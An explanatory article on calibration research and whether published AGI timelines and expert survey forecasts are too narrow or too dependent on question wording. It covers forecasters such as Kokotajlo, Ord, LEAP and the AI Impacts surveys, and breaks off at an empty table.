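# Are AI timeline and risk estimates too narrow? What calibration research implies

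## What does it mean for a range of dates or a probability to be too narrow or too confident?

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually summarize it with a median, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance the event will have happened, and a range, such as 2030 to 2050. Some also publish a probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Psychologists have studied both kinds of estimate on other subjects since the 1960s, and one of their most repeated findings is that people's ranges for uncertain quantities are too narrow.

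In a forecast, the level of ability matters as much as the date. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, but definitions vary widely, so a date for AGI is only as clear as its definition. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, is a stricter standard that requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A forecaster can therefore put AGI in 2032 and HLMI in 2045 without contradiction.

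### Width and bias

A forecaster's 80% interval runs from her 10th percentile to her 90th. She sees a 10% chance that the event happens before the interval starts and a 10% chance that it happens after the interval ends or never happens. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and frequency, so if she is well calibrated and gives many such intervals, about 80% of them will contain the true date. The share that do is her hit rate, or coverage. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* sets out the usual test, which counts a hit rate below the stated confidence as overconfidence and a hit rate above it as underconfidence.

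A low hit rate can have more than one cause, though. Suppose four forecasters gave 80% intervals in 1990 for ten future events. Everything in the table is invented, and the intervals in bold contain the true year.

| Event | True year | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2004 | **1994–2010** | **1999–2005** | **2002–2018** | 2007–2013 |
| 2 | 2006 | **2005–2021** | 2010–2016 | 2013–2029 | 2018–2024 |
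| 3 | 2021 | **2007–2023** | 2012–2018 | **2015–2031** | **2020–2026** |
| 4 | 2009 | **2002–2018** | **2007–2013** | 2010–2026 | 2015–2021 |
| 5 | 2024 | 2006–2022 | 2011–2017 | **2014–2030** | **2019–2025** |
| 6 | 2012 | **2008–2024** | 2013–2019 | 2016–2032 | 2021–2027 |
| 7 | 2018 | **2009–2025** | **2014–2020** | **2017–2033** | 2022–2028 |
| 8 | 2010 | 2011–2027 | 2016–2022 | 2019–2035 | 2024–2030 |
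| 9 | 2022 | **2010–2026** | 2015–2021 | **2018–2034** | 2023–2029 |
| 10 | 2019 | **2013–2029** | **2018–2024** | 2021–2037 | 2026–2032 |
| Hits | | 8 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Average score | | 19 | 28 | 39 | 62 |

A is calibrated. B's intervals have the same midpoints as A's but are too narrow, and B's six misses split evenly between events that came early and events that came late. This fault is called overprecision. Soll, Palley and colleagues describe it in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* as putting too much probability around a favoured answer, given how accurate one is. C is biased: the intervals are as wide as A's but sit eight years too late, so all five misses are events that came before C expected them. D is both overprecise and biased.

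B and C have nearly the same hit rate but need different remedies. B should use wider intervals. C could also reach eight hits by widening, but the intervals would have to be 24 years across. Moving C's existing 16-year intervals back by eight years would achieve the same hit rate. So a run of missed AI forecasts is not evidence of overprecision until we check which side of the intervals the misses fall on.

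The last row of the table uses a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The score for an 80% interval is its width in years, plus ten points for every year by which the truth falls outside it, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster moves the end of her interval one year later. This adds one point to her score for certain, but removes ten if the event comes later still. The move improves her expected score as long as she thinks the chance of a later date is above one in ten, so she does best by ending the interval at her 90th percentile. By the same reasoning, she does best by starting it at her 10th. Making intervals too wide also worsens the score. Intervals 40 years wide around A's midpoints would contain all ten events but score 40, slightly worse than C.

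B's intervals are sharper than A's, meaning they are more concentrated. A sharper forecast tells its reader more, provided that the forecaster is calibrated. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, judge forecasts by their sharpness, subject to calibration. They note that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the events that follow. Anyone can measure the width of a published timeline today, but assessing its calibration also requires outcomes.

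### Dates and events

A forecaster needs a range or several percentiles to express her uncertainty about a date, because the date could take many values. A single probability is enough for an AI catastrophe before 2100, which either happens or does not. The two forms convert into each other. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, gives the example that a question about Brazil's population can always be reworded as a proposition, such as that the population exceeds 85 million. Similarly, an 80% interval of 2030 to 2050 for AGI implies a 10% chance that AGI arrives before 2030.

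A forecaster's date ranges are too narrow if the true date falls outside them more often than her stated confidence implies. Her probabilities are overconfident if they are too close to 0 or 1, so that events she calls 95% likely happen less often than that and events she calls 5% likely happen more often. An overconfident probability of catastrophe can therefore be either too low or too high.

The Brier score for a single event is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the forecaster believes the probability is *q*, her expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². She can only affect the second term, which is zero when she reports *q*. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe how to split the average Brier score over many forecasts into the uncertainty of the events themselves, the forecaster's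 calibration, and her "resolution", which is her ability to sort events into groups that happen at different rates. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the probability every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

How overconfident people appear also depends on whether they are asked for a range or a probability. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked for ranges on questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight and found substantial overconfidence, but much less when people chose between two answers. In an experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, subjects who had to name the ends of a 98% range missed the truth 34% of the time, while subjects who gave probabilities for values the experimenters had picked missed only 5% of the time. A small comparison among weather forecasters found the opposite,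 so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the findings on ranges bear more directly on AI timelines than on probabilities of catastrophe.

### What people's ranges contain

The research on ranges began with a draft that Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard circulated in 1969, and that Cambridge University Press put online as *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (2013). Students who already knew the basics of decision analysis gave percentiles for a set of almanac-style quantities. 46% of the true values fell outside the students' 98% ranges, when only 2% should have. A second group gave 99.8% ranges and missed 40% of the time. A third group gave values they would consider "astonishingly" low and high, and the true value fell outside those limits on 38% of the questions.

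Alpert and Raiffa then tried training. They had new groups answer ten questions, gave them a detailed report on their results, urged them to spread their extreme values, and had them answer ten more. In two of these groups, misses on the 98% ranges fell from 39% to 23%. In the remaining group, they fell from 21% to 9%. These were real improvements, but the final rates were still several times the correct rate of 2%.

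Lichtenstein and colleagues collected this and later experiments and concluded that the bias was nearly universal, with 20 to 50% of true values falling outside 98% ranges. One of the studies they cover closely resembles technology forecasting. Thirty-one people gave ranges for 14 quantities, such as the US consumer price index at the end of 1970, with years of past data in front of them. The true value fell outside their ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, they would have had no misses if they had used the historical minimum and maximum as their range.

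Some forecasters give ranges of about the right width. In two experiments, weather forecasters gave 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature and missed 27% and 21% of the time, close to the 25% expected with perfect calibration. They had the advantage of learning the answer every day. Some of the miss rates in laboratory studies may be partly due to the choice of questions, since a short quiz can happen to include too many with surprising answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that nobody can be well calibrated on deceptive questions.

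That worry does not apply to professionals who forecast the same variables every quarter. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters, economists divide their probability among bins, such as growth of 1 to 2% or 2 to 3%. Campbell and Moore examined 16,559 of these forecasts, made since 1968. On average, the economists were 53% confident that they had picked the right bin but were right 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. The forecasts had little optimistic bias, according to an abstract in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). The economists resemble B in the table rather than C.

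However, an average over all forecasts hides differences between short-range and long-range ones. Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, used the same survey in *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) to compare the economists' squared errors with the variance they had stated. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times too large, so the typical error was roughly 1.4 to 2 times what the forecasters allowed for. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the economists were, if anything, too cautious. The estimates are imprecise, and for inflation they never rule out good calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues' review includes a classroom simulation of factory scheduling with the same pattern, in which subjects missed 7% of the time one "day" ahead and 32% three days ahead. AI timelines run to years or decades.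 A ratio measured at two years shouldn't be extrapolated to twenty, but the trend gives no reason to expect better calibration at longer horizons.

The Philadelphia Fed also averages the economists' answers. Liberty Street Economics reports that in May 2024 the average forecaster gave a 40% probability that core inflation for the year would be between 2.5 and 2.9%. Such an average is a pooled distribution, as published AI timelines often are. Its spread reflects both the uncertainty each forecaster states and the disagreement among them. The pooled variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. A panel of people who are each far too confident can therefore produce a wide pooled range if they are confident in different answers.

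### What expertise changes

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested whether specialists do better because they know more. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information-technology professionals to give 90% ranges for the same 40 quantities. Half the quantities were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert in one half and novice in the other. This design controls for differences in age or education between the groups.

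On questions that asked for a percentage, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference too small to be reliable. The experts' midpoints were closer to the truth, which should have raised their hit rate, but their ranges were also narrower, which lowered it. On questions that asked for a quantity, experts again had smaller errors but did not give narrower ranges. Their ranges contained the truth somewhat more often than novices' did, 43% of the time compared with 36%, but both rates were far below 90%.

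Other people do not expect this. When McKenzie and colleagues asked a new group of students to predict the results for the percentage questions, the students guessed that experts would be right about 75% of the time. Their guess about novices was roughly correct, and they correctly predicted that experts would give narrower and better-centred ranges.

An AI specialist's knowledge is a reason to take her central date seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust the width of her range, since she has probably used some of that knowledge to narrow it. Knowing how current systems work might not bring even her central date closer to the truth. The IT professionals were answering questions about an industry that already existed, and they might have half remembered some of the facts, whereas no AI researcher has seen AGI arrive.

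One explanation for narrow ranges is that people want to be useful. McKenzie and colleagues compare two estimates of the price of a house, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide estimate was right, but many people would still prefer the narrow one. Readers can also see immediately that a range is narrow, but may wait years to learn whether it was right. In a post he co-wrote for the forum LessWrong, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern argues that this trade-off between accuracy and informativeness explains many of the findings on overprecision, so narrow ranges need not be a sign of irrationality. This may well be right about motives, but it makes little difference to someone who has to plan around the range, because the "80%" a forecaster attaches to an interval she chose for its informativeness is still wrong.

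### A single open forecast

Lichtenstein and colleagues note that a probability of 0.7 isn't invalid just because the proposition turns out to be false. But if someone gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true, something is wrong with her assessments. The evidence builds up slowly as the number of propositions grows. Even if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten independent 80% intervals, there is about a 12% chance that six or fewer will contain the true value.

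A forecast that is still open has no outcome to check it against. Suppose a researcher publishes an 80% interval of 2029 to 2033 for AGI. A reader cannot tell from its width whether the interval is miscalibrated, because a forecaster who knew a great deal would also give a narrow one. The reader can ask what the researcher knows that would justify four years rather than twenty, and how her earlier intervals turned out. The laboratory and survey results are a reason to ask, because they justify some initial suspicion of a new forecaster from a similar population. But they describe groups of people over many questions, so the reader should then correct that suspicion using the researcher's own record, if she has one.

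## How wide are the AGI date ranges that people publish?

Forecasters who publish a full distribution for AGI rarely give a range of only a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for expecting AGI soon. Yet Forethought's *Broad Timelines* reports that in March 2026 his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. He was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and his median was 2030. He thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance of reaching the milestone by then. He put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on anything later.

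Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gave a wider range in *Broad Timelines*. He forecasts transformative AI, loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He stood by these figures in a July interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, and said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

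Wide ranges were also common in 2023. That year Kokotajlo, the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, each gave a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Forethought points out that the other leading estimates Epoch AI collected that year all had 80% intervals at least 50 years wide. Central dates can still move quickly. In surveys of AI conference authors, the median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

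### Skew and the single year

These distributions have a short early tail and a long late one because AGI cannot arrive before the day of the forecast but could arrive centuries afterwards. Uncertainty about the speed of progress also makes the late tail longer than the early one. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is ten advances away and expects one a year. If progress is twice as fast as she expects, AGI comes five years early, and if it is half as fast, ten years late. The AI Futures Project adds that growth in computing power and research labour is slower in later years, which stretches the late tail further.

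In a distribution with this shape, the most likely year comes before the median. This difference has caused confusion about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) of how superhuman AI might arrive. The title refers to their most likely year. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that some of the articles implied the group had been confident in the 2027 date, and that some compared an old most likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to December 2030, but comparing it with the old most likely year exaggerated the change. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports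 that by April his and Lifland's medians had moved about a year and a half earlier again.

Ord argues that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the moment when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. If a calibrated forecaster names many medians, about half of them will pass without the event. The most likely year is even less suitable as a deadline. By Kokotajlo's own figures in March, his most likely year had a 73% chance of passing without the milestone. Ord also thinks almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean something like 3 to 5 years. The public may therefore believe that AI forecasters are far more precise than they claim to be.

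### An expert panel

The best current source for the views of a larger group is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer forecasting questions every month. LEAP puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public. Many of the experts do not build AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 of them: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

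In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. LEAP's definition requires a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave a probability of 80%. If it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

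The range 2039 to 2065 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100, so it is not the middle half of the experts' whole forecast. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 0.8 to include that chance gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional quartiles are the years in which the conditional probability reaches 31, 62.5 and 94% (25, 50 and 75% divided by 0.8). If we draw straight lines between the published points, these years are about 2042, 2057 and 2091. The middle half of the forecast grows from 26 years to roughly 49, and the median moves seven years later. The 90th percentile falls after 2100, if AGI comes at all, so an 80% interval does not end this century.

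This calculation is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers, and the 2091 figure depends heavily on how the experts would spread their probability between 2065 and 2100. The date also depends partly on how quickly the panelists would agree that a system met the definition. If they were slow to agree, the date would be later than the system's arrival. People already disagree about whether current systems qualify. In February 2026, a piece in *Nature* argued that existing AI should count as AGI.

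### A survey of best guesses

At the turn of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest surveyed 421 people, mostly early in their careers, about AI progress over the coming year and also asked when they expected HLMI. Half expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040, according to Epoch AI. This frequently quoted spread shows how much respondents' answers differed, but it is easy to mistake for a single forecaster's interval.

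The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the survey's aggregate forecast is the median of respondents' own medians, and puts the HLMI figure at 2030. The 90% therefore almost certainly means that nine in ten respondents had a median date of 2040 or earlier, not that a typical respondent was 90% sure of HLMI by 2040. If every respondent had given a median of 2030 with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2070, the survey would have shown no spread, even though each respondent was very uncertain.

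The respondents also came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, so they probably agreed with each other more than AI researchers in general do. The definition of the milestone is uncertain too, since Epoch AI's version of HLMI covers every task and seems to include robotics, while the AI Futures Project's covers only cognitive tasks.

### Company leaders

The narrowest ranges come from people who run AI companies. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he said that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would possibly arrive by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, he gave a one in twenty chance that it would arrive after 2030. A year later, Kokotajlo gave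 about a one in two chance that a similar milestone would arrive after 2030.

Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in their April 2025 scenario that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Those deadlines have not passed, but the leaders have done fairly well on shorter-range forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected slower progress than occurred. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted for six months' time took six to 18 months. A reader could therefore roughly keep the leaders' central dates but want the range to end later.

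### November 2026

Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, mainly because METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think AI will probably become able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Kokotajlo, one of the group, had put that chance at 23% in August, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. This is a large shift in three months, although 2027 was already inside the interval he gave in March.

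The November figures assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group had adopted a similar condition in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged that its earlier forecasts had not made clear whether they allowed for a slowdown. Anyone who thinks governments or companies might slow AI down would need to put more probability on late dates than these forecasts do.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar change. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027, but attaches no probability to either date. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reported an estimate from Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center. Christiano saw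 a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slowed development, which leaves a two in three chance that it would take longer.

Erdil has moved less. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both men agreed that this gap was not huge. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but a forecaster with a late median can still see a serious chance of something dramatic in the next two years if their distribution is wide.

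The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks these updates are in the right direction but worries that some people have overreacted. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and argues that a plan is bad if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### The ranges compared

The table shows each forecast in years from the date it was made. The ratio is the late end of the range divided by the early end. The forecasts use different milestones, so the table is better for comparing the widths of the ranges than for comparing who expects AGI first.

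| Forecast | Type | Milestone | Median | Range | Years ahead | Ratio | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | Individual | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80%: 2027 to after 2050 | 1 to 25+ | 25+ | Unclear |
| Ord, March 2026 | Individual | Could take over the world; doubles rate of progress | 2038 | 80%: 2029 to 2126 | 3 to 100 | 33 | None stated |
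| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Group | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 2050 | 50%: 2039 to 2065 | 13 to 39 | 3 | Happens before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, condition removed | Group | Same | About 2057 | 50%: about 2042 to 2091 | 16 to 65 | 4 | None |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Group | Automates all white-collar work | – | 35–65% chance before 2028 | About 1 | – | No deliberate slowdown |
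| Erdil, November 2026 | Individual | Full automation | 2040 | – | 14 (median) | – | None stated |
| AI Digest respondents, about January 2025 | Group | HLMI | 2030 | 90% of respondents by 2040 | 15 | – | None stated |
| Amodei, February 2025 | Individual | "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" | – | In words: 2026 to 2030 | 1 to 6 | 6 | None stated |

Ord's interval is up to four times as wide as Kokotajlo's in years, but their ratios are similar. If most of the uncertainty is about the speed of progress, comparing ratios is fairer, because a forecaster who expects AGI in 4 years and one who expects it in 12 can be equally unsure about speed. Someone deciding when to finish a project still needs the interval in years.

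We need to convert LEAP's 50% range to an 80% range before comparing it with the others. If waiting times follow a lognormal curve, a standard shape with a long late tail, a threefold 50% range corresponds to roughly an eightfold 80% range. So although the experts' conditional range covers decades, it is proportionally narrower than Kokotajlo's, partly because the condition excludes every date after 2100.

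Ord's range and Kokotajlo's range from March are very wide, and so is LEAP's once we remove the condition. However, most of Kokotajlo's range falls after his median. He put 40% of his probability into the three years or so between his 10th percentile and his median, and spread another 40% over at least twenty years after that. The part of Ord's range before the median covers about nine years. Kokotajlo's distribution could therefore be overprecise about the next few years even though his whole interval is wide.

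Amodei's 2025 statement is narrow. The November 2026 forecasts are harder to judge because they have no late end, but those with around half their probability in the next 14 months are very concentrated at the early end. The laboratory findings on overprecision give most reason to question forecasts like these.

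## How much do AI researchers' dates depend on the wording of the question?

AI researchers' best-known timeline estimates come from a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 survey. The team emailed about 20,000 people who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. They offered $50 for completing the survey, which took about 16 minutes, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to take part.

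These answers date from October 2023. Grace wrote in *FAQ* (2025) that she had run another wave in 2024 and that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had not published them by June 2026. Zhang and colleagues reworded the definition of HLMI in their 2019 survey, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that this makes much of their data hard to compare with the other waves.

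The 2023 survey is still the best evidence on wording, because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned different versions of the questions. Some respondents dated HLMI, which requires machines to outdo human workers at every task. Others dated the full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The survey also split each group in half, and each half gave its answers in a different form. Nobody answered both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But random groups this large should hold similar views on average, so a big difference between their answers must come from the questions.

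### Naming a year or naming a probability

In one form, respondents named the number of years until the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the other, they gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. (The 40 was a mistake in the first survey, and the researchers kept it for consistency.) Either way, a respondent gives three points on a curve, so someone with a settled view should give points on the same curve in both forms.

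Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts, gives the median answer to each question.

| Form | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 5, 20 and 50 years | 40, 70 and 100 years |
| Chance within 10, 20 and 40 (FAOL: 50) years | 10%, 30% and 50% | 0%, 2% and 10% |

Respondents who were asked to name years gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20. Those asked to name probabilities gave it the same chances within 10 and 40 years, twice as long. Grace and colleagues found the same doubling after fitting curves to the answers. The 50% date was 17 years away (2040) when respondents named years and 34 years away (2057) when they named probabilities. Where respondents had studied made less difference, as those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI about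 11 years earlier than everyone else.

The effect also appears for narrower milestones. When respondents gave probabilities, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. When they instead named the year in which the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% chose 2043 or later.

Many respondents probably had no date in mind and worked one out from the numbers in the question. Only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. Someone asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years can type a low percentage if that feels too soon, but someone asked for the year with a 10% chance must commit to a date. Respondents cannot have understood the milestone differently in the two forms, since both halves read the same definition. Grace lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions across question forms among the survey's main limitations.

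In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents who gave probabilities had later dates than those who gave years. Random carelessness would mostly cancel out across hundreds of people, but this difference went in the same direction each time. The form of the question therefore biases the answers, and a larger sample would not remove that bias.

The wording seems to affect the proportional width of people's forecasts less than it affects the dates. In both forms of the question, the 50% point for HLMI is four times as far away as the 10% point. From the laboratory experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, we would expect wider distributions when people give probabilities for values someone else has chosen. Here the distributions were wider in years, with the two points 30 years apart rather than 15, but not in proportion, because both points were twice as far away.

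### From three answers to one curve

To combine the two forms, Grace and colleagues turned each person's three answers into a curve showing the probability that the milestone is feasible by each year. They first removed sets of answers that made no sense, such as those in which the probability fell over time. About 200 people had given at least one set like that. They then fitted a gamma distribution to each remaining set and averaged the curves, year by year. They averaged probabilities instead of dates because they had entered "never" as 100 million years, which made the mean date useless. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

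A gamma distribution starts at zero, rises to a peak and has a long tail of late dates. Two numbers fix its shape, so it can match two of a respondent's points exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that the fitted curve sometimes matched two points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent left a 10% chance of a date more than 150 years away, but the fitted curve left only 0.02%. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor.

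These errors matter little for the average forecast, which barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with flexible curves that passed through all three points.

A better fit cannot help with dates beyond the range of the respondents' answers, though. People who named years said nothing about what happens after their 90% date. The problem is worse for those who gave probabilities for FAOL. The latest date they considered was 50 years away, in 2073, and half of them gave a probability of 10% or less for FAOL by then. For those people, the 50% date comes entirely from extending the curve. Grace and colleagues' median for FAOL, 2116, is 43 years after the last date these respondents considered. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the averaged curve does not reach 80% until 2843. That year depends far more on the long tails of the fitted curves and the treatment of "never"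 than on anyone's forecast.

### Whose uncertainty does the average show?

The averaged HLMI curve reaches 10% in 2027, 50% in 2047 and, in Adamczewski's reconstruction, 80% in 2110. Its 80% interval, from 10% to 90%, is therefore more than 83 years wide. Individual respondents were usually much less uncertain. Someone who gave the median answer to all three questions about years would have an 80% interval from 2028 to 2073, or 45 years. The average is wider because it also includes the differences between people and between question forms. Even among people who answered the same form, the middle 70% of answers for the 50% point ranged from 7 to 50 years away.

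For FAOL, the average is even less like an individual's view. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities for 2100 from respondents' curves and found one large cluster near zero and another near one. The average for that year is close to a half mainly because it combines people who were nearly sure of opposite answers, not because the typical researcher was very uncertain.

Grace and colleagues' charts also show a narrow 95% confidence band around each average. The band shows how precisely the average is estimated, and it is narrow because the sample is large. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

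Adamczewski recommends publishing the spread of individual answers alongside a combined forecast. He pools the HLMI and FAOL answers and takes the median curve instead of the mean, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of respondents' answers for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. He has little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and the median always gives a more concentrated forecast.

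### Every task and every occupation

The gap between the two milestones is much larger than the gap between the two forms. The median date is 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years, and the gap was more than 60 years in all three waves. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, FAOL should come first, because its definition requires only that the machines could be built.

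Small differences between the two questions might account for some of the gap. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the FAOL group could have allowed for wars or other disasters that would delay automation. The HLMI curve passes 50% in 2047, while the FAOL curve reaches only 20% in 2051. For disruption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to see at least a 60% chance that it would prevent automation that would otherwise be feasible by 2051. That probability seems far too high for disruption to be the main reason.

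Respondents may also have understood the milestones differently. Grace and colleagues told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption", but "full automation of labour" sounds like a world in which people have lost their jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, mistakenly says that this milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. Language models drafted most of that text and human researchers checked it. If they missed the error, some respondents who had 16 minutes for the whole survey probably made it too.

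Another explanation is that the FAOL group thought about harder cases. Before dating FAOL, they dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and dated that too. Many chose jobs in computing, mathematics or science. "Every task" is abstract, so it is easy to date without picturing any particular task. Someone who has just imagined a machine replacing a surgeon is likely to be more cautious. The survey's other dates support this explanation, because respondents put the automation of surgeons and AI researchers later than HLMI, even though a machine that does every task would already be doing both jobs.

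It is unclear from the answers which of the two dates is closer to what researchers believe. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median time for these areas to reach human level would be 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. However, this estimate covers only the areas the respondents worked in, and human-level performance in each area would not necessarily produce a machine that can do everything.

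I suspect concrete examples and talk of jobs both contributed, and neither would move the date by decades if respondents had firm views. We can't separate their effects using this survey, because everyone who gave a date for full automation of labor (FAOL) had first given dates for individual occupations. Leaving out the occupation questions for a random half of the group would show how much they matter.

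Works that cite the survey rarely report the gap. Adamczewski checked 20 of them and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither.

### Adding a wording error to a range

Sarma and colleagues say that, for a single definition of AGI, the framing of the question can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. This is a little less than the 17-year gap between the two forms of the HLMI question. Suppose a forecaster's 80% interval spans 20 years under one wording, and an equally good wording would have moved her whole forecast 15 years later. Since we do not know which wording brings her closer to the truth, how much wider should her interval be?

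The wording error will sometimes offset her other errors, so it should not just be added to the width. If the wording error is independent of the others, their variances add. If it also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the gap between the two wordings, or 7.5 years, its own 80% range is about 19 years wide. The combined width is then the square root of 20² + 19², or about 28 years. With a 10-year gap, it is about 24 years.

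| Width of original 80% interval | After a 10-year wording gap | After a 15-year wording gap |
|---|---|---|
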